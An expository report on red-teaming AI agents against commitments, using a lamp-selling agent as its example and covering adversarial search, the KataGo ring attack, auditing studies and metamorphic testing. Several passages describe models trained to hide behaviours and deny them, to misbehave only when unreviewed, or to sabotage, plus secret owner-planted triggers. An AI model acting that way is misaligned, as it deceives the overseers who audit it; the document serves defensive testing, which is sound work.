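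The score also has to measure what the testers are looking for. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched six open-weight language models for prompts that trigger strange or harmful behaviour, and collected over 1,300 patterns. An automated judge scored the replies, and the searches often found prompts that scored well because of gaps in the judge's rubric. For example, an early version of the self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. The researchers had people review the results and revised each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. In the shop, a score based on the lowest number in the agent's replies would favour conversations about a $15 lampshade, even if the agent kept its commitment.

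### The main methods and the access they need

| Method | How it picks the next situation | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | Improves one situation step by step, then starts again from a new one | The policy's outputs and a score |
| Evolutionary search | Alters and combines the best situations in a pool | The policy's outputs and a score |
| Trained adversary | Trains a second agent by rewarding it for violations | Very many runs against an unchanging policy |
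| Adaptive stress testing | Also rewards the second agent for keeping events likely | The same, plus a model of how likely events are |
| Failure predictor | Runs the situations that another model rates as most likely to fail | Records of earlier failures, often from training |
| Gradient search | Calculates which changes would improve the score | The policy's weights |

Restarts are necessary because a step-by-step search can get stuck where every small change makes the score worse. Evolutionary search reduces this problem by keeping a varied pool of candidates. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a version that joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the two match. A tester could similarly join two conversations at a point where the agent has just quoted $45 in both.

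A tester who has the policy's weights can estimate the effects of thousands of small changes to a situation from one calculation, instead of running the policy once for each. This helps less when the situation is text, because the calculation describes tiny changes and a message can only change by whole words or parts of words. The tester still has to run the policy on the most promising candidates to see whether they break the commitment.

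Searches over exact wording also tend to produce messages that no ordinary customer would send. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched instead for categories of query, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. They generated many realistic queries in each category and averaged the scores of the replies. One of their algorithms trains the model that proposes the categories, while the other uses a strong language model to identify what the worst queries so far have in common. Across seven models and 12 principles of conduct, both algorithms found categories that produced worse replies than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. An owner can use this method to learn which ordinary customers are likely to cause violations, but a buyer trying to cause one needs only a single message that works.

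### Training an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had already learned two-player games. A finished policy no longer changes, so an adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn the game as a single-player problem. The robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, without access to the robots' weights.

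In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up, by lying in contorted positions that led the runner to move badly. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time. But in a sumo game, where a wrestler loses by falling over, the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of three victims.

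An adversary of this kind can beat a strong policy without being a strong player. According to *SUB-PLAY* (2024), adversaries trained against Go programs that outperform human champions beat those programs over 77% of the time, but lose to ordinary Go enthusiasts. A shop that tests its agent only against the best negotiators could therefore miss the opponents that would exploit the agent.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

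Some failures are possible but not worth reporting. Another car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving system can prevent every such crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions, by training a second agent to choose the disturbances in simulated encounters. Its reward has three parts:

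- a fixed reward if the aircraft nearly collide
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if they don't
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent learns to reach a near-collision by the most likely route. The method doesn't require access to the simulator's internal state. It controls events by setting the seed of the random number generator, and returns to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds. An extension runs two systems side by side and searches for situations in which only one fails, which would help a shop compare an updated agent with the old one.

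Later work applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning reached likelier failures more efficiently than the tree search used for aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues used the method to find more failures, and likelier ones, than their baseline methods found.

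The reward for likelihood steers the search away from unusual messages. An owner who wants to fix the violations that ordinary customers will cause should keep it, but a tester worried about a buyer choosing the message should drop it.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Many tests report only a pass or a fail, not how close the agent came to failing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how to search for failures in such tests. One of their agents drove a simulated car. The tester chose the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other agent controlled a simulated humanoid with 21 joints. The tester chose its initial standing pose, and a fall counted as a failure.

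The researchers wanted a model that predicts the probability of failure from the track or pose. But the typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes after training for about 300,000, so collecting enough failures to train a predictor would have taken longer than training the agent. Instead, they used the training log, which contained many failures by earlier versions of the agent. They trained the predictor on this log, with the stage of training as an additional input, and it learned which tracks and poses are difficult. To search, the researchers drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

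| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Speed-up including the predictor's training | 27 times | 61 times |

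A simpler search, which replayed every starting condition on which the agent had failed in training, often found a failure much sooner than random testing did. For one humanoid agent, however, it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starting poses but still fell from others. With the right weights, the same predictor also estimated the failure rate using 14 to 34 times fewer episodes than plain sampling.

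Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't sufficient unless weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If a selling agent learned early in training to resist sad stories and later developed a weakness for bulk orders, the predictor could miss the new weakness. The tester also needs the training log, which the owner controls, and an owner who planted an exception could leave out the relevant episodes.

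Later methods kept the training log and improved the predictor or the search. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) introduced INDAGO, which trains a classifier on the logged starting conditions and outcomes, then uses evolutionary or step-by-step search to find conditions with a high predicted risk of failure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, trained a model to predict the whole episode, including the agent's own actions, and then whether it ends in failure. Each method could run 50 tests in the real simulator. In a parking task, the best combinations with the new predictor found an average of 14.5 new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best combinations with older predictors and 0.5 for random testing. The averages for the new and older predictors were 12.2 and 6.8 in a driving task, and 21.5 and 17.6 in a humanoid task, where the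 difference could be chance.

Xu and colleagues also corrected two problems that had made earlier results look better than they were. First, some failures in a training log no longer occur with the finished agent. When the researchers reran the logged parking situations, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Second, searches that start from known failures may return those same failures, so the researchers counted only failures that weren't already in the log.

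### How the adversary's settings affect the result

A trained adversary has its own settings, such as how fast it learns and for how long. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained simulated walking robots with six different defences against adversaries that slightly distort what the robot observes. They attacked each defence with 432 versions of one adversary, which differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of versions against one defence were mostly different from the strongest 5% against another. A buyer can't distort a selling agent's observations in this way, but the same problem applies to any trained adversary. A tester who tunes an adversary on one agent and reuses it on the next may therefore call the second agent robust when the adversary is just badly tuned.

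Andam and colleagues used 2,328 adversaries per agent in their main comparison, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They also showed that averages over adversaries can hide catastrophic failures. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median failed catastrophically against some adversaries, while a lower-ranked agent never did. They propose reporting the worst result and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst X% of results for a chosen X.

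Suppose 100 adversaries each bargain with two selling agents over the price of a lamp. Against Agent A, 98 of them get the price no lower than $45, but two get the lamp for $10. Against Agent B, all 100 get it for $41.

| Lowest price obtained | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $45 | $41 |
| Mean | $44.30 | $41 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | $31 | $41 |
| Worst | $10 | $41 |

Agent A has the better median and mean, but only Agent A broke the commitment. For a commitment that covers every situation, the worst result matters most. That result is hard to interpret without knowing the number and variety of adversaries, because adding adversaries can make it worse but never better. CVaR shows whether bad results are confined to one or two adversaries, but the ranking can depend on the share of adversaries chosen. In one walking task, the researchers' own method beat an older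 one on the worst 1% to 2% of adversaries and lost to it on larger shares.

### What a violation proves, and what a failed search proves

A violation refutes the commitment no matter how the tester found it, as long as the commitment covers the situation and the violation is repeatable. Changing the agent's internal activations until it accepts $30 doesn't show that a buyer could get the same result with messages. A search that runs thousands of conversations and keeps the best will also pick up violations that happened by chance, so the tester should rerun the chosen message. If 5 of 100 fresh runs violate the commitment, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance probability is 1.6% to 11.3%, which is entirely above a threshold of 1%.

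A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Lee and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally can't prove the absence of failures, whereas exhaustive checking can but doesn't scale to large systems. If a tester restarts a search 60 times from independently drawn messages and never finds a violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that another restart would find one less than 5% of the time. This bound applies only to restarts that use the same kinds of starting message and the same changes, score and number of steps, so it doesn't cover a buyer who searches differently.

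Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, and the runner learned to beat it. A tester who reused that adversary would have passed the runner. But when the researchers repeated the whole search, they found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the runner's way.

Searches are weakest when only a violation changes the score. If a secret four-word phrase triggers the violation and any three of its words have no effect, a black-box search over a 10,000-word vocabulary amounts to guessing among 10¹⁶ possible phrases.

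### Measuring a search with planted violations

A tester can measure how strongly a failed search suggests that an agent has no violation by planting violations in copies of the policy and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the real agent has a violation of the same kind. If the search finds 90% of the planted violations but none in the real agent, that chance falls to 9%. It falls only to 30% if the search finds 58% of the planted violations and none in the real agent.

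Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the 58% figure in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. A language model acting as investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Naming the behaviour is related to finding a situation that triggers it, but isn't the same task.

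Success rates varied widely across behaviours and training methods. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker concealment training. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and had stronger concealment training. A single detection rate therefore means little unless the planted violations resemble the ones the tester is worried about.

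Small experiments also leave the detection rate uncertain. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor caught all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Catching three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

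Prompting barely detects some planted behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls. The researchers then trained a small part of each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, and the models that already had it hidden learned it faster. This test requires access to the weights and a guess about the behaviour. In the lamp shop, the guess is easy because the tester already knows to look for sales below $40. But the test doesn't find the message that triggers such a sale, so it can raise suspicion but can't show that the policy breaks the commitment. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the test gives false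 alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

Planted violations may also be easier to find than natural ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, 2022) ran eight fuzzers on ordinary software for more than 80 years of computer time. The fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs in 16 test programs, but none of the 50 known natural bugs in the same collection. The planted bugs tended to lie close to the paths that a fuzzer follows anyway. A tester who plants a weakness for sad stories in the lamp agent and then searches with sad stories would get a similarly inflated detection rate.

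An owner's secret exception can be harder to find than either kind, because the owner can choose a trigger that no gradual search will reach. A tester working for the café should therefore also have someone else plant such exceptions, and report their detection rate separately, even if it is zero.

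## Who finds a violation first, the testers or a later adversary?

A violation that the testers miss does harm only if someone else finds it. But a buyer needs to find only one that they missed, so the testers have to find every violation that a buyer could exploit.

### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a numerical example of this imbalance. A large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test the program for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the bugs before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, he can do 10 million hours of testing a year.

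With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy can expect to find one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000 in that year, but that is 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that Brian has missed Paddy's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's, which would require 100 million hours of testing a year.) After ten years, Brian has found about a tenth of the bugs, and Paddy has found about ten to choose from.

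Anderson considers three things that might help Brian, the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 helpers, but together they still do only a hundredth as much work as Brian. A single repair may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a common programming error. Or the developers can make the security-critical part of the program so small that testers can find all its bugs.

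### A budget for each side

The same reasoning applies to violations of a commitment. Suppose the number of violations in a policy follows a Poisson distribution with mean *k*, and a search finds each one at a rate of *λ* per hour. The testers search for *T* hours and repair everything they find. An adversary then searches for *A* hours.

1. Each violation escapes the testers with probability e^(−*λT*). The number left is therefore also Poisson, with mean *k* · e^(−*λT*).
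2. The adversary finds each remaining violation with probability 1 − e^(−*λA*), so the number the adversary finds is Poisson with mean *m* = *k* · e^(−*λT*) · (1 − e^(−*λA*)).
3. A Poisson count with mean *m* is zero with probability e^(−*m*).

The adversary therefore finds at least one violation with probability

1 − exp(−*k* · e^(−*λT*) · (1 − e^(−*λA*)))

With Anderson's inputs, Paddy, the attacker, has a 62.8% chance of finding a bug in the first year that Brian, the tester, hasn't found. If Brian had done no testing, the chance would have been 63.2%. To lower Paddy's chance to 5%, Brian would have to test for about 300 years before Paddy started.

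Testers do better with a smaller problem. Suppose a policy has 1,000 violations on average, each takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and the adversary has only ten hours.

| Testers' hours | Violations left on average | Adversary's chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 368 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 135 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 39% |
| 5,300 | 5 | 5% |

After 1,000 hours, the testers have searched 100 times as long as the adversary will and repaired nearly two thirds of the violations, but the adversary still almost always finds one. The testers need about 5,300 hours to reduce the adversary's chance of success to 5%. After about 9,900 hours of testing, even an adversary with unlimited time would have only a 5% chance, because usually no violations would remain.

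### When some violations are much harder to find

That last result is too optimistic because the model assumes all violations are equally hard to find. In practice, testers find the easy ones first and then make slower and slower progress.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this slowdown in nearly 300 open-source programs, using two popular fuzzers. They recorded when each fuzzer made its discoveries and calculated how many it would have made in the same time on more machines. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

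Böhme and Falk use Google to illustrate how much computing power it takes to find more bugs. Suppose its fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs. Google then rents 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. This pattern arises when the bugs' discovery rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, and it disappears if all bugs are equally easy to find.

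In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson reaches a similar result from theory. After *t* hours of testing and repair, a large program's failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, not exponentially. This corresponds to about the same number of bugs in every tenfold range of discovery rates, or a density of *c*/*λ* for some constant *c*. Putting that density into the budget model gives the average number of violations that the adversary finds:

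∫ (*c*/*λ*) · e^(−*λT*) · (1 − e^(−*λA*)) d*λ* = *c* · ln(1 + *A*/*T*)

The adversary's chance of success is then 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *A*))^*c*.

Suppose the policy again has 1,000 violations, but 100 of them take between one and ten hours to find, another 100 take between ten and 100 hours, and so on up to ten billion hours. The constant *c* is then about 43. The table compares how long the testers must search in the two cases if the adversary has ten hours.

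| Adversary's chance | Testers' hours, equal rates | Testers' hours, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,700 | 620 |
| 5% | 5,300 | 8,500 |
| 0.5% | 7,600 | 87,000 |
| 0.05% | 9,900 | 870,000 |

When some violations are easier to find than others, the testers do better at first, because they can quickly remove the easy ones and the adversary rarely has time to find the hard ones. After that, cutting the adversary's chance of finding a violation to a tenth takes ten times as many hours of testing, whereas it would take only about 2,300 more hours if all violations were equally easy to find.

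With unequal rates, only the ratio of the two budgets matters. In this example, the testers must search about 850 times as long as the adversary to hold the adversary to a 5% chance of finding a violation they missed. If both sides search equally long, whether for 1,000 hours or a million, the adversary finds about 30 violations that the testers missed. The required ratio is much lower when there are fewer violations, about 21 to one with five per hundredfold range of rates, as in the Google example. Repairs that remove a whole class of violations can therefore help more than a longer search. However, the evidence for this pattern comes from ordinary software, and a neural network's violations may be distributed differently.

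### What favours each side

Disclosing the policy makes violations easier for both sides to find. If it speeds up every search tenfold, that is the same as multiplying both *T* and *A* by ten, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Anderson concludes that, in an ideal world, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. This depends on both sides having the same access. If the shop's testers can only send messages to the agent, and the shop then publishes the agent's weights, only the adversary's search speeds up. An owner who plans to release the weights should therefore give them to the testers first.

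The adversary also searches later, possibly with stronger models and better methods. When Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners about their results, one replied that better search methods can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. A violation that would have taken a million hours to find with last year's methods may take only ten hours to find with next year's.

An adversary with a copy of the weights can also search offline, where the shop can't limit the number of attempts. Keeping the weights secret only partly protects the shop if the agent is built on a public model, since an attack developed on that model may work on the agent too. A reseller may also spend far more on the search than the shop paid its testers.

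Some people who find violations have a reason to keep quiet. Anderson describes a US intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. The agency could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. A buyer who tests the lamp agent and finds a message that gets a lamp for $30 faces a similar choice. The shop could pay for reports, but it would have to offer more than the buyer expects to save by using the message.

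The testers' main advantages are that they move first and can repair what they find before anyone exploits it. They can also pool their work, which is especially useful if they search in different ways. Anderson notes that a program can look very reliable after long testing by one person, then quickly show several bugs when someone else tests it. But testers have to share what they find. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 simpler ones that made no use of their own. People may also leave the work to others. Anderson cites an analysis by the economist Hal Varian finding that people do too little when security depends on everyone's combined effort. The café might skip its own tests, hoping other customers will run theirs.

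### An attack on a superhuman Go program

Research on the board game Go illustrates these advantages against a strong policy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. They could run its network on any position but had no access to its weights. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

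Training the researchers' first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers fixed this with a rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

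Repeating the attack on the repaired KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with a search of 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which the program is much stronger than the best human players. It won 95.7% against the repaired version. Even when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on a single graphics processor). KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training was also a search for ways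 to beat KataGo, and that search used about seven times as much computation.

Go players had practised and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. Once they had found it, people could easily use it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other people used it to beat several other leading programs.

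### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo's search was limited to 32 steps. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with a search of 4,096 steps.

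Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each defended program. The first defence was the developer's continued training on ring positions. For the second, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

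| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same, with another adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
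| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the new program had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary's total includes all of the original adversary's training. Adapting the original adversary to the new program took about 410 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues also use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost, which lowers the original adversary's share from 14% to 10%.

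All three defences failed, but not in every respect. After the nine rounds, KataGo won nearly all its games against the adversaries it had trained on, as long as it could look ahead a little. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender, so finding the next weakness was the bottleneck.

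Most of the new attacks still used rings that differed slightly in size, position or contents. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo's training on some rings didn't carry over reliably to others. The 91% attack in the table was an exception, since it led KataGo to give away two stones in a way that revived a dead group. These results undermine the budget model's assumption that a repair removes a violation for good, because a repair may remove only one version and leave close variants for the adversary to find.

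*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later network that mixes the type of layers used in KataGo with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's measured success was 24% for this network and 70% for a similar one without transformer layers. The test reused old games, so it doesn't measure how the new network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They defeated 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them, although most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

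Tseng and colleagues consider Go unusually favourable for defence, because programs play far better than people and an adversary can make only a limited number of moves. A buyer, by contrast, can send the lamp agent almost any text. But the shop's commitment is much simpler than winning at Go, because a few lines of code can compare a price with $40. Nobody can write a similarly short rule that prevents the Go program KataGo from losing.

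### Repair after disclosure

Finding a violation first helps most before the shop discloses the policy, because the shop can still retrain the agent as often as it likes. After disclosure, others rely on the policy because they have tested that particular version. If the shop could replace it whenever it found a violation, it could also replace it with a version that ignores the floor. The café would have to test every new version, and until it had, it would be relying on the shop's word again.

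If someone finds a message that gets a lamp for $30, the shop must either leave the policy alone, so that every buyer who learns the message can use it, or change the policy and end the commitment based on the old version. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might defend itself by updating while an adversary is still learning to beat it. A shop with a frozen policy can't do this, and it wouldn't see an adversary practising offline.

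The shop and the café could soften the dilemma by agreeing in advance on which repairs are allowed. The shop could reserve the right to add rules that make the agent refuse more offers, but never fewer. Such a rule can't create a new sale below $40, so the café wouldn't have to repeat its tests of the price floor. But the rule could break a different commitment, such as a promise to sell to anyone who offers $40. It may also be too narrow, like the rule against early passing, which stopped KataGo's first adversary but not the second.

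The shop could also limit the commitment to a fixed period, such as three months, and then disclose a newly tested version. This gives an adversary less time with each version, but the adversary can reuse earlier work. Wang and colleagues adapted their adversary to the retrained KataGo with about half the computation they had used to train the original adversary. Testers can also reuse their methods and past findings, but they have to finish before each new version goes into use, while an adversary can keep searching until that version expires.

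## Does the policy treat the same offer alike when it is reworded?

KataGo learned to defend against some rings of stones and still lost to slightly different ones. A selling agent could be similarly vulnerable to changes in wording. It might refuse $35 when a customer asks plainly but accept it when the customer describes it as a way to avoid losing a sale. A reframing is a rewording or rearrangement of an offer that leaves its terms unchanged. Testers can use metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed for programs whose correct output nobody knows, to check how an agent handles reframings.

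### Testing a relation instead of an answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way roads. Confirming that a route is the shortest can be as hard as finding it. But the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester runs the program in both directions. If the two distances differ, the program has an error, and the tester can tell without knowing the right distance. The tester can also pick a stop along the route and check that the shortest distances from A to the stop and from the stop to B add up to the total.

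A metamorphic relation is a condition of this kind, which a correct program must meet across two or more related inputs and their outputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, survey 93 studies that combine the method with language models. They stress that a relation is only a necessary condition, so a violation reveals a fault, but a program can satisfy the relation and still give wrong outputs.

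The lamp shop's tester knows that the agent should refuse any offer below $40. An offer of $45 may have no single right answer, because the lamp is listed at $60 and the agent might reasonably hold out for more. But if the agent accepts "$45", it should also accept "forty-five dollars". A relation can also allow the answer to change in only one direction. For example, an agent that accepts $45 should also accept $46 when the offer is otherwise worded the same.

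Someone who cares only about the price floor still has a reason to test offers above it. If rewording an offer changes the agent's decision at $45, it may also change the decision at $39, which is below the floor. A tester can find changed decisions at $45 long before finding a rare violation.

### When two offers are the same

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines two descriptions of a game as payoff-equivalent if they offer the same moves, perhaps under different names, and every combination of moves gives each player the same payoff. Two offers to the lamp agent are therefore equivalent if each reply open to the agent leads to the same result for both sides. The table applies this test to seven kinds of reframing.

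| Change | The offers are equivalent if | A different reply is reasonable if |
|---|---|---|
| Currency or unit: "$540 for a dozen" or "$45 each" | The amounts match after conversion and the quantity is the same | The shop pays a conversion fee or bears the risk that the exchange rate moves |
| Order of terms: price first or delivery date first | No term depends on an earlier one | The order shows which term matters most to the buyer |
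| Gain or loss: "accept and you gain a sale" or "refuse and you lose a sale" | Both describe the same two outcomes | One version adds a fact, such as a competing offer |
| Language: English or Gujarati | The translation keeps every term and the same degree of firmness | The shop can't provide a contract or support in that language |
| Names and roles: "I'm Anna" or "I'm Omar", a teacher or a nurse | The name or role has no bearing on the deal | The role changes the terms, as with a tax-exempt charity |
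| One message or several | The agent sees the whole offer before it answers | The agent has to answer the first part before it sees the rest |
| Irrelevant detail: "it's raining here" | The detail affects neither cost nor risk | The detail matters after all, such as a fourth-floor address without a lift |

Rewording can change the meaning by accident. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must judge whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels". If a tester replaces "car" with the broader word "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows. A model that changes its answer is right, but the test would record a fault. To avoid this, *LGMT* translates statements into formal logic, rewrites them with rules that preserve their truth, and translates them back, so that "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".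 Only the translation back into ordinary language can then change the meaning.

Without such precautions, false alarms are common. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 relations. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for individual relations. Some of these failures were false alarms, because the rewording had changed the meaning or the answers differed harmlessly. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) traces 31% of the false alarms in question answering to a similarity score that rated equivalent answers as different. Comparing numbers for equality caused no false alarms of this kind. The lamp shop's tester should therefore compare the agent's decisions and prices, not the wording of its replies.

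Splitting an offer into several messages needs particular care because it can change the offer's context. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) tests dialogue systems by removing, repeating or reordering the questions in a conversation. It then checks automatically whether each remaining question still has the context it needs, and the system should give the original answer only if it does. This revealed 51% more bugs per test case than the best method that alters single messages. However, each question in *MORTAR* has one factual answer, while in a negotiation the agent's own replies also change the context. If a buyer first asks about the price and the agent says $50, a later offer of $45 responds to that figure, which it wouldn't if the buyer had put everything in one message.

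The tester can be less careful when rewording offers below $40, because the commitment requires the agent to refuse them all, whatever the circumstances. A rewording that adds a competing offer or a sick relative is still a valid test of the floor, as long as the price and the goods stay the same.

### Testing 200 offers in ten wordings

The lamp shop's tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the terms of 200 offers for one lamp, 100 of them between $30 and $39.99 and 100 between $40 and $49.99.
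2. Express each offer in a plain wording and in nine reframings, using the same nine for every offer. Ask someone who hasn't seen the terms to read them off each message, and correct any message that they read differently.
3. Run the agent once on each of the 2,000 messages, starting a new conversation every time, and record whether it accepts.
4. Run each plainly worded offer another nine times, to see how often the decision changes without any rewording.
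5. Count the offers whose decision changed at least once, separately for the ten wordings and for the ten runs of the plain wording.
6. Compare each reframing with the plain wording, offer by offer.
7. Report the result for the worst wording beside the average.

The procedure takes 3,800 runs, or $38 at one cent per run. Suppose the decision changes at least once for 46 of the 200 offers (23%) across the ten wordings, and for 14 (7%) across the ten runs of the plain wording.

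The fourth step is necessary because even a little randomness adds up over repeated runs. An agent that departs from its usual answer in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, a study of models' advice on matters such as medical treatment and investments. They stated the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. In a follow-up with three models, answers to the two versions disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons, while repeated answers to the same version disagreed in 7.1%, so most of the disagreement between versions came from the wording.

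For the sixth step, suppose the agent accepts 60 of the 200 offers in the plain wording and 78 in the loss wording. Its decision differs between wordings on 30 offers, of which it accepts 24 only in the loss wording and six only in the plain one. If the wording made no difference, each of these 30 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to six would have a probability of about 0.14%. This is McNemar's test, which ignores the 170 offers on which the agent makes the same decision in both wordings.

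Pairing the offers makes the test much more sensitive. A tester who compared 78 acceptances with 60 as if they came from different offers would get a probability of about 6% and might dismiss the difference as chance. The tester also makes nine comparisons, one for each reframing, so keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% means requiring a probability of at most 0.05/9, or about 0.56%, in each. The paired comparison for the loss wording meets that threshold.

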